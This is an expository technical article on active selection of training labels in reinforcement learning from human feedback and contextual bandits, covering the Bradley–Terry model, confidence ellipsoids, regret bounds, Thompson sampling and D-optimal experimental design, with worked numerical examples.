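# Active data selection in contextual bandits and in reinforcement learning from human feedback

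## What an active learner chooses and how it is judged

In active data selection, or active learning, a machine-learning system picks the examples that people will label for its training. The usual alternative is random sampling, where examples are chosen regardless of what the system has learned so far. Active selection is worth considering when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels cost money.

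Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. In each comparison, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. A language model can write thousands of candidate responses, but a person has to judge every pair that goes into the training data. Much of the theory about which pairs to choose comes from older work on the bandit problem, in which a learner finds out about its options only by trying them. Experimental results differ on how much deliberate selection saves over random selection, partly because the experiments do not all measure the same thing.

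### What a label costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on collecting preference data at scale, reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each comparison. They completed 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for roughly nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher cost of $1.30 to $1.55 per example, calculated by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 examples it paid for. In medical applications, a single label may require expert knowledge and careful judgement, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out, which makes collection hard to scale at any price.

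Another language model can label the data for far less money. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost at one to two cents per comparison, including the cost of writing the responses. They trained three open models to compare human-labelled and AI-labelled data at equal cost. At budgets up to $1,000, human data never gave better results. But most of the benefit of AI-labelled data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, while human data kept improving the models. With $13,000 of human comparisons on helpfulness, two of the three models outperformed their best versions trained on AI-labelled data. None did on summarisation.

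Active selection uses extra computation to reduce the number of labels needed, since it generates and scores many candidates for every pair it sends out for labeling. The extra computation is worthwhile when a label takes ten minutes of a doctor's time, but it may not be when a label costs a cent.

### One cycle of learning from feedback

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) ran a simple version of the cycle in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. Their system draws 32 prompts at random from a corpus, and a small language model, Gemini Nano, writes 100 candidate responses to each. For each prompt, a selection rule, which is a score for ranking possible queries, picks two of the 100 responses. A larger model that simulates human choices then compares each pair and returns a one-bit answer. The system refits its reward model, which scores a response to a prompt, on the most recent answers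 and uses the refitted model to help pick the next 32 pairs.

Full RLHF has one more step, in which the language model itself changes. Its policy π, the rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt, shifts towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write the objective as

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

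where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. Dwaracherla and colleagues left the policy alone: at test time their system writes 100 responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward.

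How often the policy is updated is a separate question from how the system picks its pairs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes three schedules. Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the original model, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy. Periodic RLHF trains a new reward model and policy at intervals (every 400 batches of 64 comparisons in the paper's experiments), using all the labels collected so far, and the new policy writes the next responses. Online RLHF updates both models after every batch of 64, so its responses are always on-policy, meaning the current policy wrote them.

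A learner can be online without being active. In Asghari and colleagues' plain online system, the current model writes sixteen responses to a prompt and the system sends two of them to the annotator at random. An experiment that compares an active online learner with a passive offline one therefore mixes the effect of active selection with the effect of learning online.

### Contextual bandits and duels

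A contextual bandit is a repeated choice problem. In each round the learner sees a context, picks one of several actions and observes the reward of that action only. In *Proportional Response*, Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023) consider uses such as healthcare, where the context describes a patient, the actions are treatments, and nobody learns how the patient would have done on another treatment. The learner's goal is to find a good policy, which here means a mapping from contexts to actions.

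Numerical rewards are often hard to obtain. People find it easier to say which of two search results they prefer than to score either one. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and observes only which one wins. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) added contexts to this problem in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. In their web search example, the query and the user form the context, and the two actions are candidate rankings of documents. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) contrasts this with the ordinary problem, in which the learner picks one action and observes a numerical reward.

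RLHF fits the second description closely. The prompt is the context, the responses are the actions, and the annotator's verdict is the outcome of the duel. Dwaracherla and colleagues call their problem a contextual dueling bandit, and Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built the data-collection pipeline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* on the same analogy. The analogy is weakest on the size of the action set. A textbook bandit has a short list of arms that return every round, whereas each prompt has its own possible responses, too many to list.

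Duels also make it less obvious what "best" means. Suppose three annotators rank responses a, b and c as abc, bca and cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator is consistent. Dudík and colleagues therefore look for a randomised policy that wins at least half its duels against any rival, and such a policy always exists. Most work on RLHF makes the simpler assumption that such cycles don't occur.

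### The Bradley–Terry model

The simplifying assumption is that every response has a single hidden reward, and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Because the model ranks responses by a single numerical reward, it cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

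The mathematics becomes simple if the reward is linear. Let φ(x, y) be a list of features of the prompt and response, for instance the last internal layer of a language model, and let r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y) for an unknown weight vector θ. Write z for the difference vector φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The probability that the first response wins is then σ(θᵀz), and estimating θ is ordinary logistic regression with z as the input. If ℓᵢ is 1 when the annotator prefers the first response of comparison i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ = σ(θᵀzᵢ), the maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that maximises

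∑ᵢ [ ℓᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − ℓᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ].

The gradient of this sum is ∑ᵢ (ℓᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ, so each label pushes the weights along its own difference vector by an amount equal to the prediction error. If the model gave the first response a 0.9 chance of being preferred, the push is 0.1z when the annotator agrees and −0.9z when the annotator disagrees. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) extends the construction to whole sequences of actions by summing the features along each sequence before subtracting.

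Predictions about comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, and a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of z. As Liu and colleagues note, only the directions of θ that affect these differences can be identified. Each comparison the learner chooses therefore gives information about θ only along that comparison's difference vector.

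### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

Suppose a reward model gives two responses an even chance. There are two quite different reasons why it might.

Perhaps the model was trained only on comparisons of English text, and these responses are in Welsh. Readers of Welsh might agree almost unanimously on which is better. The uncertainty is epistemic because it concerns the reward function, and more data would remove it.

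The other possibility is that people really are split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53, and annotators differ over how much detail they want. This disagreement is label noise, which more labels would measure more precisely but not remove.

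*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, separates the two with a standard identity. If p_θ is the preference probability under weights θ, and θ varies over its plausible values, then

variance of the label = Var(p_θ) + E[p_θ(1 − p_θ)].

The first term is epistemic and the second is noise. In the necklace case, every plausible θ might give 0.5, so the terms are 0 and 0.25. In the Welsh case, half of the plausible values of θ might give 0.95 and half 0.05, so the terms are about 0.20 and 0.05. Both cases have an average prediction of 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25, so the average prediction alone is not enough to distinguish them. Entropy can be split in the same way as variance. The epistemic term is then the information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief about θ.

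Noise of this kind is common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. They also found that standard reward models predict a winner almost as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree, so a reward model's predicted probability is an unreliable guide to how noisy the next label will be. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels carry no signal, because the annotator had no preference to report. The Bradley–Terry model treats all of these labels as random draws with a fixed probability for each pair.

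### What there is to select

Most published rules choose which pair of responses to label. One experiment has 100 candidate responses per prompt, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline uses 30 language models to write responses, which gives 435. Neither experiment chooses the prompts. A learner could choose them too, and use its labels on the kinds of request it handles worst.

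The learner could also choose the annotator. Liu and colleagues describe models in which annotator j prefers the first response with probability σ(βⱼ(r₁ − r₂)). An annotator with βⱼ near zero answers almost at random, while one with a large βⱼ follows the reward closely. The value of a question therefore depends on who receives it, and the same person may be reliable about cookery but unreliable about tax law. Finally, the learner may decline to ask. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a version of the dueling bandit in which the learner must at every step either choose a pair to compare or stop and give its recommendation.

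The source of the candidates limits all these choices. With a fixed pool, the learner can score every candidate and return later to those it skipped, but the responses may come from an earlier version of the model. In a stream, comparisons arrive one at a time, and the learner must either request a label for each one immediately or discard it. Generating new responses in every round keeps the candidates current with the policy, but each round then requires generating and scoring a new set.

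### Four goals

Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action. Cumulative regret adds it up over all rounds, so every poor choice counts, including those made to learn. For duels, Busa-Fekete and colleagues give a common definition that averages the shortfalls of the two actions. Under this definition, a round has zero regret when the learner pits the best action against itself, even though that duel yields no information.

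Simple regret counts only the final choice. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) uses two kinds of trial to explain how this differs from cumulative regret. In a trial on severely ill patients, each wrong treatment does harm, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company testing face creams cares only about the cream it eventually sells. Paid annotation looks more like the second case, since comparing two bad responses costs no more than comparing two good ones. Testing pairs of chatbot answers on customers is closer to the first.

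Minimizing cumulative regret conflicts with minimizing simple regret in long runs. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if an algorithm guarantees cumulative regret of order ε(n) after n rounds, then for some ordering of the arms its expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2)e^(−Dε(n)), where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a constant. For good cumulative-regret algorithms, ε(n) is the logarithm of n, so simple regret falls no faster than a power of n. Trying all arms equally often makes it fall exponentially. Algorithms with low cumulative regret are slower because they rarely revisit arms that look bad, so they take longer to detect when they have misjudged one. With a small or moderate number of rounds, however, they can still give the better final choice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for contextual bandits.

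A third goal is a reward model that ranks responses accurately. The usual measure is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Simple regret measures only how well the learner finds the top response, whereas ranking accuracy also depends on whether the model orders mediocre responses correctly.

The last goal is the quality of the trained policy, which researchers measure with benchmarks or with the rate at which a judge prefers its responses to a baseline's. (Asghari and colleagues call this rate the "win rate", a term *RewardUQ* uses for ranking accuracy.) A selection rule that produces a better reward model can produce a worse policy. Melikidze and colleagues tested both on the same data, with an AI judge as annotator and DPO as the training method. Always pairing a response from a very small Qwen model with one from a large Qwen model raised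 the policy's average benchmark score by 0.137, against 0.046 for random pairs, but raised the reward model's score by only 0.100, against 0.278 for random pairs. Infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted choice is most uncertain, raised the reward model's score by 0.297, about the same as random pairs, but raised the policy's score by only 0.016.

### Four comparisons to choose from

A small example shows how selection rules differ. A reward model has two features, and the labels so far have given estimated weights of (2, 0). The covariance matrix of the estimate is diag(0.1, 1), so the weights have variances of 0.1 and 1, and their errors are uncorrelated. (Such a covariance comes from inverting the design matrix, a running sum over the difference vectors of past queries.) The learner can request one more label, for one of four comparisons.

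For a difference vector z = (z₁, z₂), the predicted reward difference is 2z₁, and the logistic function σ turns it into a preference probability. The variance of the predicted difference is 0.1z₁² + z₂². Comparison B has a predicted difference of 2 × 1.5 = 3, a probability of σ(3) ≈ 0.95 and a variance of 0.225 + 2.25 = 2.475.

| Comparison | Difference vector | Predicted reward difference | Preference probability | Variance of the predicted difference |
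|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0.95 | 2.475 |
| C | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 1.025 |
| D | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.4 |

Different selection rules pick different comparisons from this table.

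## How contextual bandits decide which action to try

Selection rules are easiest to analyse when the learner observes numerical rewards instead of preferences. Suppose the four vectors in the table above describe single actions, and the learner can try one of them and see its reward. Action D has the highest predicted reward, 4. Action B's predicted reward is only 3, but that prediction is much less certain, so B may be the better action. The rules below differ in how much weight they give to that possibility.

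### The ridge estimate and the design matrix

Let x now stand for the list of d features that describes an action in its context. In a linear contextual bandit, the reward for playing action xₜ in round t is

yₜ = θᵀxₜ + ηₜ,

where θ is an unknown weight vector and ηₜ is noise with mean zero. The list of available actions can change completely from one round to the next, and this is how the context enters the problem.

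Ridge regression estimates θ by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights:

∑ₛ (yₛ − θᵀxₛ)² + λ‖θ‖².

Setting the gradient to zero gives (λI + ∑ₛ xₛxₛᵀ)θ = ∑ₛ yₛxₛ. The matrix on the left is the design matrix V, so the estimate is

θ̂ = V⁻¹b, where V = λI + ∑ₛ xₛxₛᵀ and b = ∑ₛ yₛxₛ.

Every query adds its xxᵀ to V. The penalty λ makes V invertible even before the learner has tried actions in every direction, but it pulls the estimate towards zero. In the four-action example, V is diag(10, 1), so the learner has ten times as much information about the first weight as about the second.

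### The confidence ellipsoid and the width

Substituting the model for y into the estimate shows where its error comes from:

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹(∑ₛ ηₛxₛ − λθ).

The first term in the brackets is accumulated noise and the second is the pull towards zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then splits the error in any action's predicted reward into two factors:

|xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ| ≤ √β · w(x), where w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

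The factor w(x) is the width of the action's confidence interval, up to scaling, and √β is the same for every action. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds in all rounds at once if

√β = R√( log(det V / λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ) ) + √λ · S.

Here R bounds the scale of the noise and S bounds the length of θ. The true weights lie in an ellipsoid centred on the estimate θ̂, the set of all θ′ with (θ′ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ′ − θ̂) ≤ β. The ellipsoid is longer in directions the learner has tried less often.

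The proof is difficult because the learner picks its actions in response to earlier rewards, so the data are not independent. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, several earlier papers made a mistake by overlooking this. Their proof treats the running sum of ηₛxₛ as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. Concentration inequalities for martingales don't require independence.

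The width of an action's confidence interval depends on which actions the learner has tried, but not on the rewards they returned. The learner can therefore work out in advance how much a series of queries would narrow its intervals.

### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The OFUL algorithm (for "optimism in the face of uncertainty", linear) ranks each action by the highest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid would give it. With a finite list of actions, the same score goes by the name LinUCB, for linear upper confidence bound. Each round has four steps:

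1. Compute θ̂ = V⁻¹b.
2. Give every available action x the score xᵀθ̂ + √β · w(x).
3. Play the action with the highest score and observe its reward y.
4. Add xxᵀ to V and yx to b.

In the example, B has a width of 1.57 and D has a width of 0.63. If √β is 1, D scores 4.63 and B scores 4.57, so the learner plays D. If √β is 2, D scores 5.26 and B scores 6.15, so the learner plays B.

Thompson sampling changes only the second step. The learner draws one weight vector θ̃ from its current belief and gives each action the score xᵀθ̃. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a matching Gaussian prior, the belief is a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²V⁻¹. In the example, with σ² = 1, B scores highest in about a quarter of draws and D in the rest. Uncertain actions get tried without an explicit bonus because their scores vary more from draw to draw.

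Thompson sampling is often easier to compute than OFUL. OFUL maximises over actions and weights jointly, which is NP-hard in general for large structured action sets such as the routes through a network, as Sébastien Bubeck's lecture notes *bandit theory part ii* (2016) explain. Thompson sampling needs only one linear maximisation per round. *Geometry-Aware Bandit Algorithms* analyses both rules as members of one family, which also includes the greedy rule of always playing the action with the highest predicted reward.

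### What the determinant measures

Adding a query to the design matrix changes its determinant in a simple way:

det(V + xxᵀ) = det V · (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x).

The lecture notes *Linear Bandit* prove this by writing V + xxᵀ as V^½(I + vvᵀ)V^½ with v = V^(−½)x. The matrix I + vvᵀ stretches v by a factor of 1 + vᵀv = 1 + w(x)² and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged, so its determinant equals that factor. In the example, det V is 10. Trying B raises it to 10 × 3.475 = 34.75, while trying D raises it only to 14.

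The determinant matters because the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to β^(d/2)/√(det V). For a fixed β, trying B shrinks the set of plausible weights by a factor of 1.86, and trying D shrinks it by a factor of 1.18. The log-determinant therefore measures how much has been learned, since each one-unit increase lowers the logarithm of the volume by half a unit.

The total that a learner can gain in this way is limited. V starts as λI, whose determinant is λᵈ, so applying the identity T times and taking logarithms gives

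log(det V / λᵈ) = ∑ₜ log(1 + wₜ²),

where wₜ is the width of the action played in round t, just before the learner played it. If no feature vector is longer than L, the eigenvalues of V sum to at most dλ + TL². Their product is largest when they are all equal, so det V is at most (λ + TL²/d)ᵈ. Since u ≤ 2 log(1 + u) for u between 0 and 1, it follows that

∑ₜ min(1, wₜ²) ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)).

This is the elliptical potential lemma, and it holds however the learner chooses its actions. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and λ = L = 1, the squared widths add up to at most 138, and the chosen action can have a width of 0.5 or more in at most 309 rounds. After 309 such rounds, every action must have a width below 0.5.

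### From widths to regret

OFUL's regret in a single round is at most 2√β · wₜ, provided the true weights θ lie in the ellipsoid. The algorithm picks the action xₜ and the weights θ̃ in the ellipsoid that together give the highest predicted reward. The best action and the true weights are one of the pairs it chooses from, so θ̃ᵀxₜ is at least as large as the best achievable reward. The regret is therefore at most (θ̃ − θ)ᵀxₜ. Because θ̃ and θ both lie in the ellipsoid around θ̂, this difference is at most 2√β · wₜ.

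So a round can be costly only if the action played has a wide interval, and the lemma limits the number of such rounds. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of T regrets is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ ≥ 1,

cumulative regret ≤ √( 8βTd · log(1 + TL²/(dλ)) ).

Since β grows like d log T, the bound is of order d√T, ignoring logarithms. One factor of √d comes from the number of directions the learner has to explore, and the other from the radius of the ellipsoid. Bubeck's notes cite proofs that for some action sets every strategy has regret of this order, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The notes also give a bound of the same order for Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over a prior on θ.

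The learner can also use the determinant to decide when an update is worth making. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested a version of OFUL that recomputes its optimistic weights only when det V has grown by a fixed factor. In a two-dimensional simulation, it had similar regret with about 350 times less computation. If the factor is two, the learner recomputes the weights at most 99 times over 10,000 rounds with ten features.

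### Why low regret can mean slow learning

The trade-off between cumulative and simple regret that Bubeck and colleagues proved for unrelated arms also appears in the linear problem, where the log-determinant shows its size. Suppose the same list of actions returns every round and one of them, x*, is best. Playing x* over and over adds to V in a single direction. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that log det V is then at most about

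log(TL) + (d − 1) log(Lb),

where b is the number of rounds in which the learner played something else. All growth beyond the first term therefore comes from suboptimal actions. With ten features and λ = 1, playing one action of unit length 10,000 times raises the log-determinant from 0 to 9.2. Spreading the same rounds evenly over ten perpendicular actions raises it to 69.1.

The four-action example shows the same conflict in a single round. With √β = 1, OFUL plays D, which has the highest score. A learner that maximized only information would play B, which raises the log-determinant by 1.25, compared with 0.34 for D.

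The conflict is less severe when the contexts vary enough that the best action changes from round to round, because the greedy rule then explores by accident. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (Ruan, Yang and Zhou, 2020) cites an earlier algorithm that can safely play the action with the highest estimated reward because it assumes Gaussian features that vary about equally in all directions. Without such an assumption, the learner has to explore deliberately.

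Sometimes more exploration would reduce even cumulative regret. *Contextual Information-Directed Sampling* (Hao, Lattimore and Qin, 2022) describes a noiseless problem with two equally likely contexts. The first has k actions, one of them good and the others each adding 1 to regret. The second has an action that adds no regret and a "revealing" action that adds 1 but shows the rewards of all k actions in the first context. A learner that considers each context separately never takes the revealing action, so it searches for the good action by trial and error and incurs regret on the order of k. Planning across contexts reduces this to about 1. Upper-confidence-bound rules and Thompson sampling could have the same weakness, because neither explicitly accounts for which contexts are likely to come next.

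### The cost of exploring at random

Two simple methods keep exploration separate from exploitation. An ε-greedy learner plays a uniformly random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimated reward otherwise. An explore-then-commit learner plays random actions for the first m rounds, fits a model and then follows it.

Suppose each exploratory round in explore-then-commit adds about 1 to the regret, and random play covers all directions well, so that after m such rounds the fitted policy loses about d/√m per round. The total regret over T rounds is then about m + Td/√m, which is smallest when m is of order (dT)^(2/3), and the minimum is of the same order. With ten features and a million rounds, this comes to about 46,000, compared with 10,000 for d√T, ignoring constants and logarithms in both. An ε-greedy learner does worse if ε stays fixed, because the random rounds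 keep adding regret at the same rate and the total grows in proportion to T. Letting ε shrink like t^(−1/3) brings the growth back to T^(2/3).

A rate of T^(2/3) is sometimes the best possible dependence on T. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work on sparse problems, where only a few of many features matter. In these problems, explore-then-commit achieves the best possible rate when there are many features relative to rounds and the action set allows good exploration.

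Random play can also fail to cover the directions well. *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Zanette, Dong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features and A actions. The first action has features (1, 0), and the others are identical, with features (0, 1). Uniform play tries the first action about once every A rounds, so it needs on the order of A/ε² samples to estimate that action's reward to within ε. Splitting the rounds equally between the first action and any one of the others needs on the order of 1/ε². With 1,000 actions, uniform play needs several hundred times as many samples, and this ratio grows without limit as A increases. If there are no duplicated or rare directions, the gap can disappear.

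### Planning the exploration in advance

Some organisations cannot change their policy after every observation. Zanette and colleagues give the example of a programme that texts literacy tips to parents, where different messages suit different families. Such a programme could run one fixed experiment, for which only simple regret matters, then fit a model and use it to choose messages.

Their method plans the experiment using past contexts, without needing any rewards. A planner goes through these contexts one at a time, picks the action with the greatest width in each, and adds xxᵀ to the design matrix (scaled down if there are more past contexts than planned experimental steps). This is equivalent to running LinUCB with all rewards set to zero. The planner chooses actions using a saved copy of the matrix, which it updates only when the determinant has doubled, so the run produces a short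 list of policies. A sampler then runs the real experiment. For each new context, it draws one of the planner's steps at random and follows the policy the planner was using at that step, without adjusting to the rewards. Ridge regression on the resulting data gives θ̂, and the final policy plays the action with the highest predicted reward.

The guarantee comes from the elliptical potential lemma. Over N rounds the average width is at most about √(d/N), and √β is about √d, so the average prediction error is at most about d/√N. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about d²/ε² rounds of real data, which matches the worst-case lower bound when there are many contexts and actions. With strong regularisation, the planner also needs about d²/ε² past contexts. With λ = 1, the proof requires d times more, although the planner did not need the extra contexts in the experiments.

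OFUL's regret of d√T over T rounds also averages to d/√T per round, so in the worst case a learner that ignores rewards while collecting data learns as fast as one that responds to them. In easier problems, a learner that responds to rewards can stop testing clearly bad actions, which a fixed plan would keep sampling.

Zanette and colleagues tested the method on web search data from Yahoo, with 300 features, up to 20 documents per query and about 3,000 queries. The learner chose one document per query and saw its relevance score. The planned policy matched or beat random selection throughout, with the largest advantage when samples were few, even though relevance is not exactly linear in the features. In a simulation with 20 features, it also beat a rule that always picks the action with the longest feature vector, because that rule used its samples on a direction with large features but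 no effect on reward. The simulation was built to have many uninformative actions, so the search data are better evidence of what to expect in practice.

### Planning across contexts

A plan that is optimal for each context separately can be poor overall. Zanette and colleagues show this with an example in which k contexts share k actions and each context also has one unique action. Every action has its own direction, so there are 20 directions when k = 10. A plan made for one context alone would try its 11 actions equally often. But each context comes up only a tenth of the time, so each unique action receives 1/110 of the data while each shared action receives 1/11. If half of each context's rounds go to its unique action and the rest are split evenly among the shared ones, each direction receives 1/20 of the data. After n rounds, the largest variance is then about 20/n instead of 110/n.

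Ruan and colleagues call the general problem distributional optimal design. The aim is to find an exploration policy that minimises the squared width of the most uncertain action, averaged over the contexts likely to arrive. Treating each context separately with a G-optimal design, which minimises the largest prediction variance, can leave this average as high as d² per unit of data. They prove that some policy always reduces it to d log d or less. To construct one, they run the rarely updating version of OFUL on a long series of contexts and mix the policies it produces.

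A learner can use such a policy to learn in a few large batches. At each step, it discards actions whose confidence intervals lie entirely below another's and explores among the rest. The regret bound depends on how it chooses among the remaining actions. With K actions, d features and T rounds, and ignoring logarithms, the bound is √(dKT) for choosing at random, d√T for a separate design for each context, and √(dT) for the distributional design. With 100 actions and ten features, the bound for random choice is ten times the bound for the distributional design, and the bound for separate designs is about three times as large. These are upper bounds, so the differences in practice may be smaller.

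The learner needs very few batches when contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The number grows like log log T, where T is the number of rounds, so a million rounds need only five. In the paper's simplest algorithm, the first four batches end after 1,000, about 32,000, about 178,000 and about 422,000 rounds, and the fifth runs to the last round.

Learning the design is the difficult part. Zanette and colleagues calculate that the procedure of Ruan and colleagues requires on the order of d¹⁶ past contexts for d features, which is unworkable even with ten features. Zanette and colleagues avoid this in their own planner by using stronger regularisation. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) instead gives a simpler procedure for learning an exploration policy, similar to one that Ruan and colleagues had used only to prove that a good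 policy exists. Later work, including *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024), extends fixed exploration plans to nonlinear rewards.

### Choosing among recommenders at Walmart

*Towards the D-Optimal Online Experiment Design for Recommender Selection* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) uses the determinant to help a retailer choose among several recommendation systems. These perform about equally well offline, but each may work better for some customers than others. The actions are the recommenders, and the reward is, for example, a click. With tens of thousands of requests a second, updating a model after every click is impractical, so the method alternates between stages of exploration and exploitation. During exploration, it picks recommenders with probabilities that maximise the log-determinant of the design matrix, which is a D-optimal design.

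For example, suppose four recommenders choose from six items. The first shows items 1, 2 and 3, the second and fourth both show 4, 5 and 6, and the third shows 3, 5 and 6. Only the first provides any information about items 1 and 2. Uniform exploration gives each recommender a quarter of the traffic, so half of the traffic goes to the same list.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation built from MovieLens, a set of film ratings by 6,040 users, with four standard recommenders. Over ten runs, it found more films that users liked than ε-greedy, LinUCB or Thompson sampling did. Those methods also differ from it in how often they update the model, so comparing it with the same staged algorithm using uniform exploration isolates the effect of exploration better. The optimal design also beat uniform exploration, mainly in the early stages, and directed traffic sooner to the two strongest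 recommenders. Xu and colleagues then deployed the system for grocery recommendations on Walmart's website, but the evidence that it outperforms standard exploration comes from the simulation.

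## Choosing comparisons by the determinant of the design matrix

To estimate the whole reward function accurately, a learner can choose the comparisons that most increase the determinant of the design matrix V. As with single actions, a comparison with difference vector z multiplies det V by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z. If all labels are equally noisy, the best next query therefore has the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, the variance of its predicted reward difference. This is the idea behind D-optimal design, which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* describes as particularly popular for collecting preferences.

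### Three ways to measure the ellipsoid

The axes of the confidence ellipsoid have lengths proportional to 1/√λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of V. A D-optimal design maximises det V, which minimises the ellipsoid's volume. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of V⁻¹, which is the sum of the weights' variances. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z over the candidates z, which is the variance of the least certain prediction.

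In the four-comparison example, V is diag(10, 1). With equally noisy labels, B is the best next query by all three criteria. It raises the determinant most, lowers the trace of V⁻¹ from 1.1 to 0.45, and lowers the largest variance from 2.475 to 0.71. In other problems, the best query can depend on the criterion.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend D-optimality for practical reasons. A-optimality requires inverting the matrix, and G-optimality requires a list of the predictions that matter. Ranking designs by determinant also gives the same order whatever units the features are in, because doubling one feature multiplies the determinant of every design by four. Rescaling a feature can change which design is best by the trace, which is a problem when the features come from a language model and their scales are arbitrary.

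### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

With a large budget, it is easier to think of a design as a distribution π, which gives each candidate comparison a share of the labels. Write V(π) = ∑ π(z) zzᵀ, so that n labels produce the matrix nV(π). If the candidates span all d feature directions, the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- π maximises log det V(π), so it is D-optimal.
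- π minimises the largest zᵀV(π)⁻¹z over the candidates, so it is G-optimal.
- The largest zᵀV(π)⁻¹z is exactly d.

The proof uses the derivative of log det V(π) with respect to the share π(z), which is zᵀV(π)⁻¹z. The average of these derivatives under π is the trace of V(π)⁻¹V(π), which is d, so the largest derivative is at least d for every design. If some candidate's derivative is above d, moving a few labels to it raises the determinant. At the maximum no such candidate exists, so the largest derivative is d.

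The theorem guarantees that after n labels from an optimal design, no candidate's prediction variance exceeds d/n (ignoring rounding), however many candidates there are. It also provides a way to check an approximate solution. If the largest variance is 1.1d/n, the design is within 10% of the optimum on the G criterion. There is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d+1)/2 different comparisons, which is 55 for ten features.

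If the learner starts the four-comparison example with no labels, the optimal design gives half of the labels to B and half to D. Under this design zᵀV(π)⁻¹z is 2 for B and D, 1.01 for C and 0.06 for A, so the largest value is 2, which equals the number of features. Splitting the labels equally among all four comparisons, as random sampling does on average, gives a largest value of 3.81, for D. Random sampling would therefore need about 1.9 times as many labels to reach the same worst-case variance.

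### Computing a design

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm works on the shares. It starts from any design that covers all directions, such as the uniform one, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute zᵀV(π)⁻¹z for every candidate.
2. Find the candidate with the largest value.
3. Move some of the labels from all other candidates to that one.

The algorithm stops when the largest value is close enough to d. In the example, the first step from the uniform design moves labels to D. The step size that increases the determinant most takes D's share from 25% to 49%. To get whole numbers of labels, the learner can multiply each final share by the budget and round up, which adds at most d(d+1)/2 labels to the budget.

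Greedy selection builds a list of queries directly by repeatedly picking the candidate with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z and adding its zzᵀ to V. Each update lowers the scores of redundant queries. Adding B to the list, for example, lowers B's score from 2.475 to 0.71. If all labels are equally noisy, the learner can choose a whole batch this way before seeing any answers.

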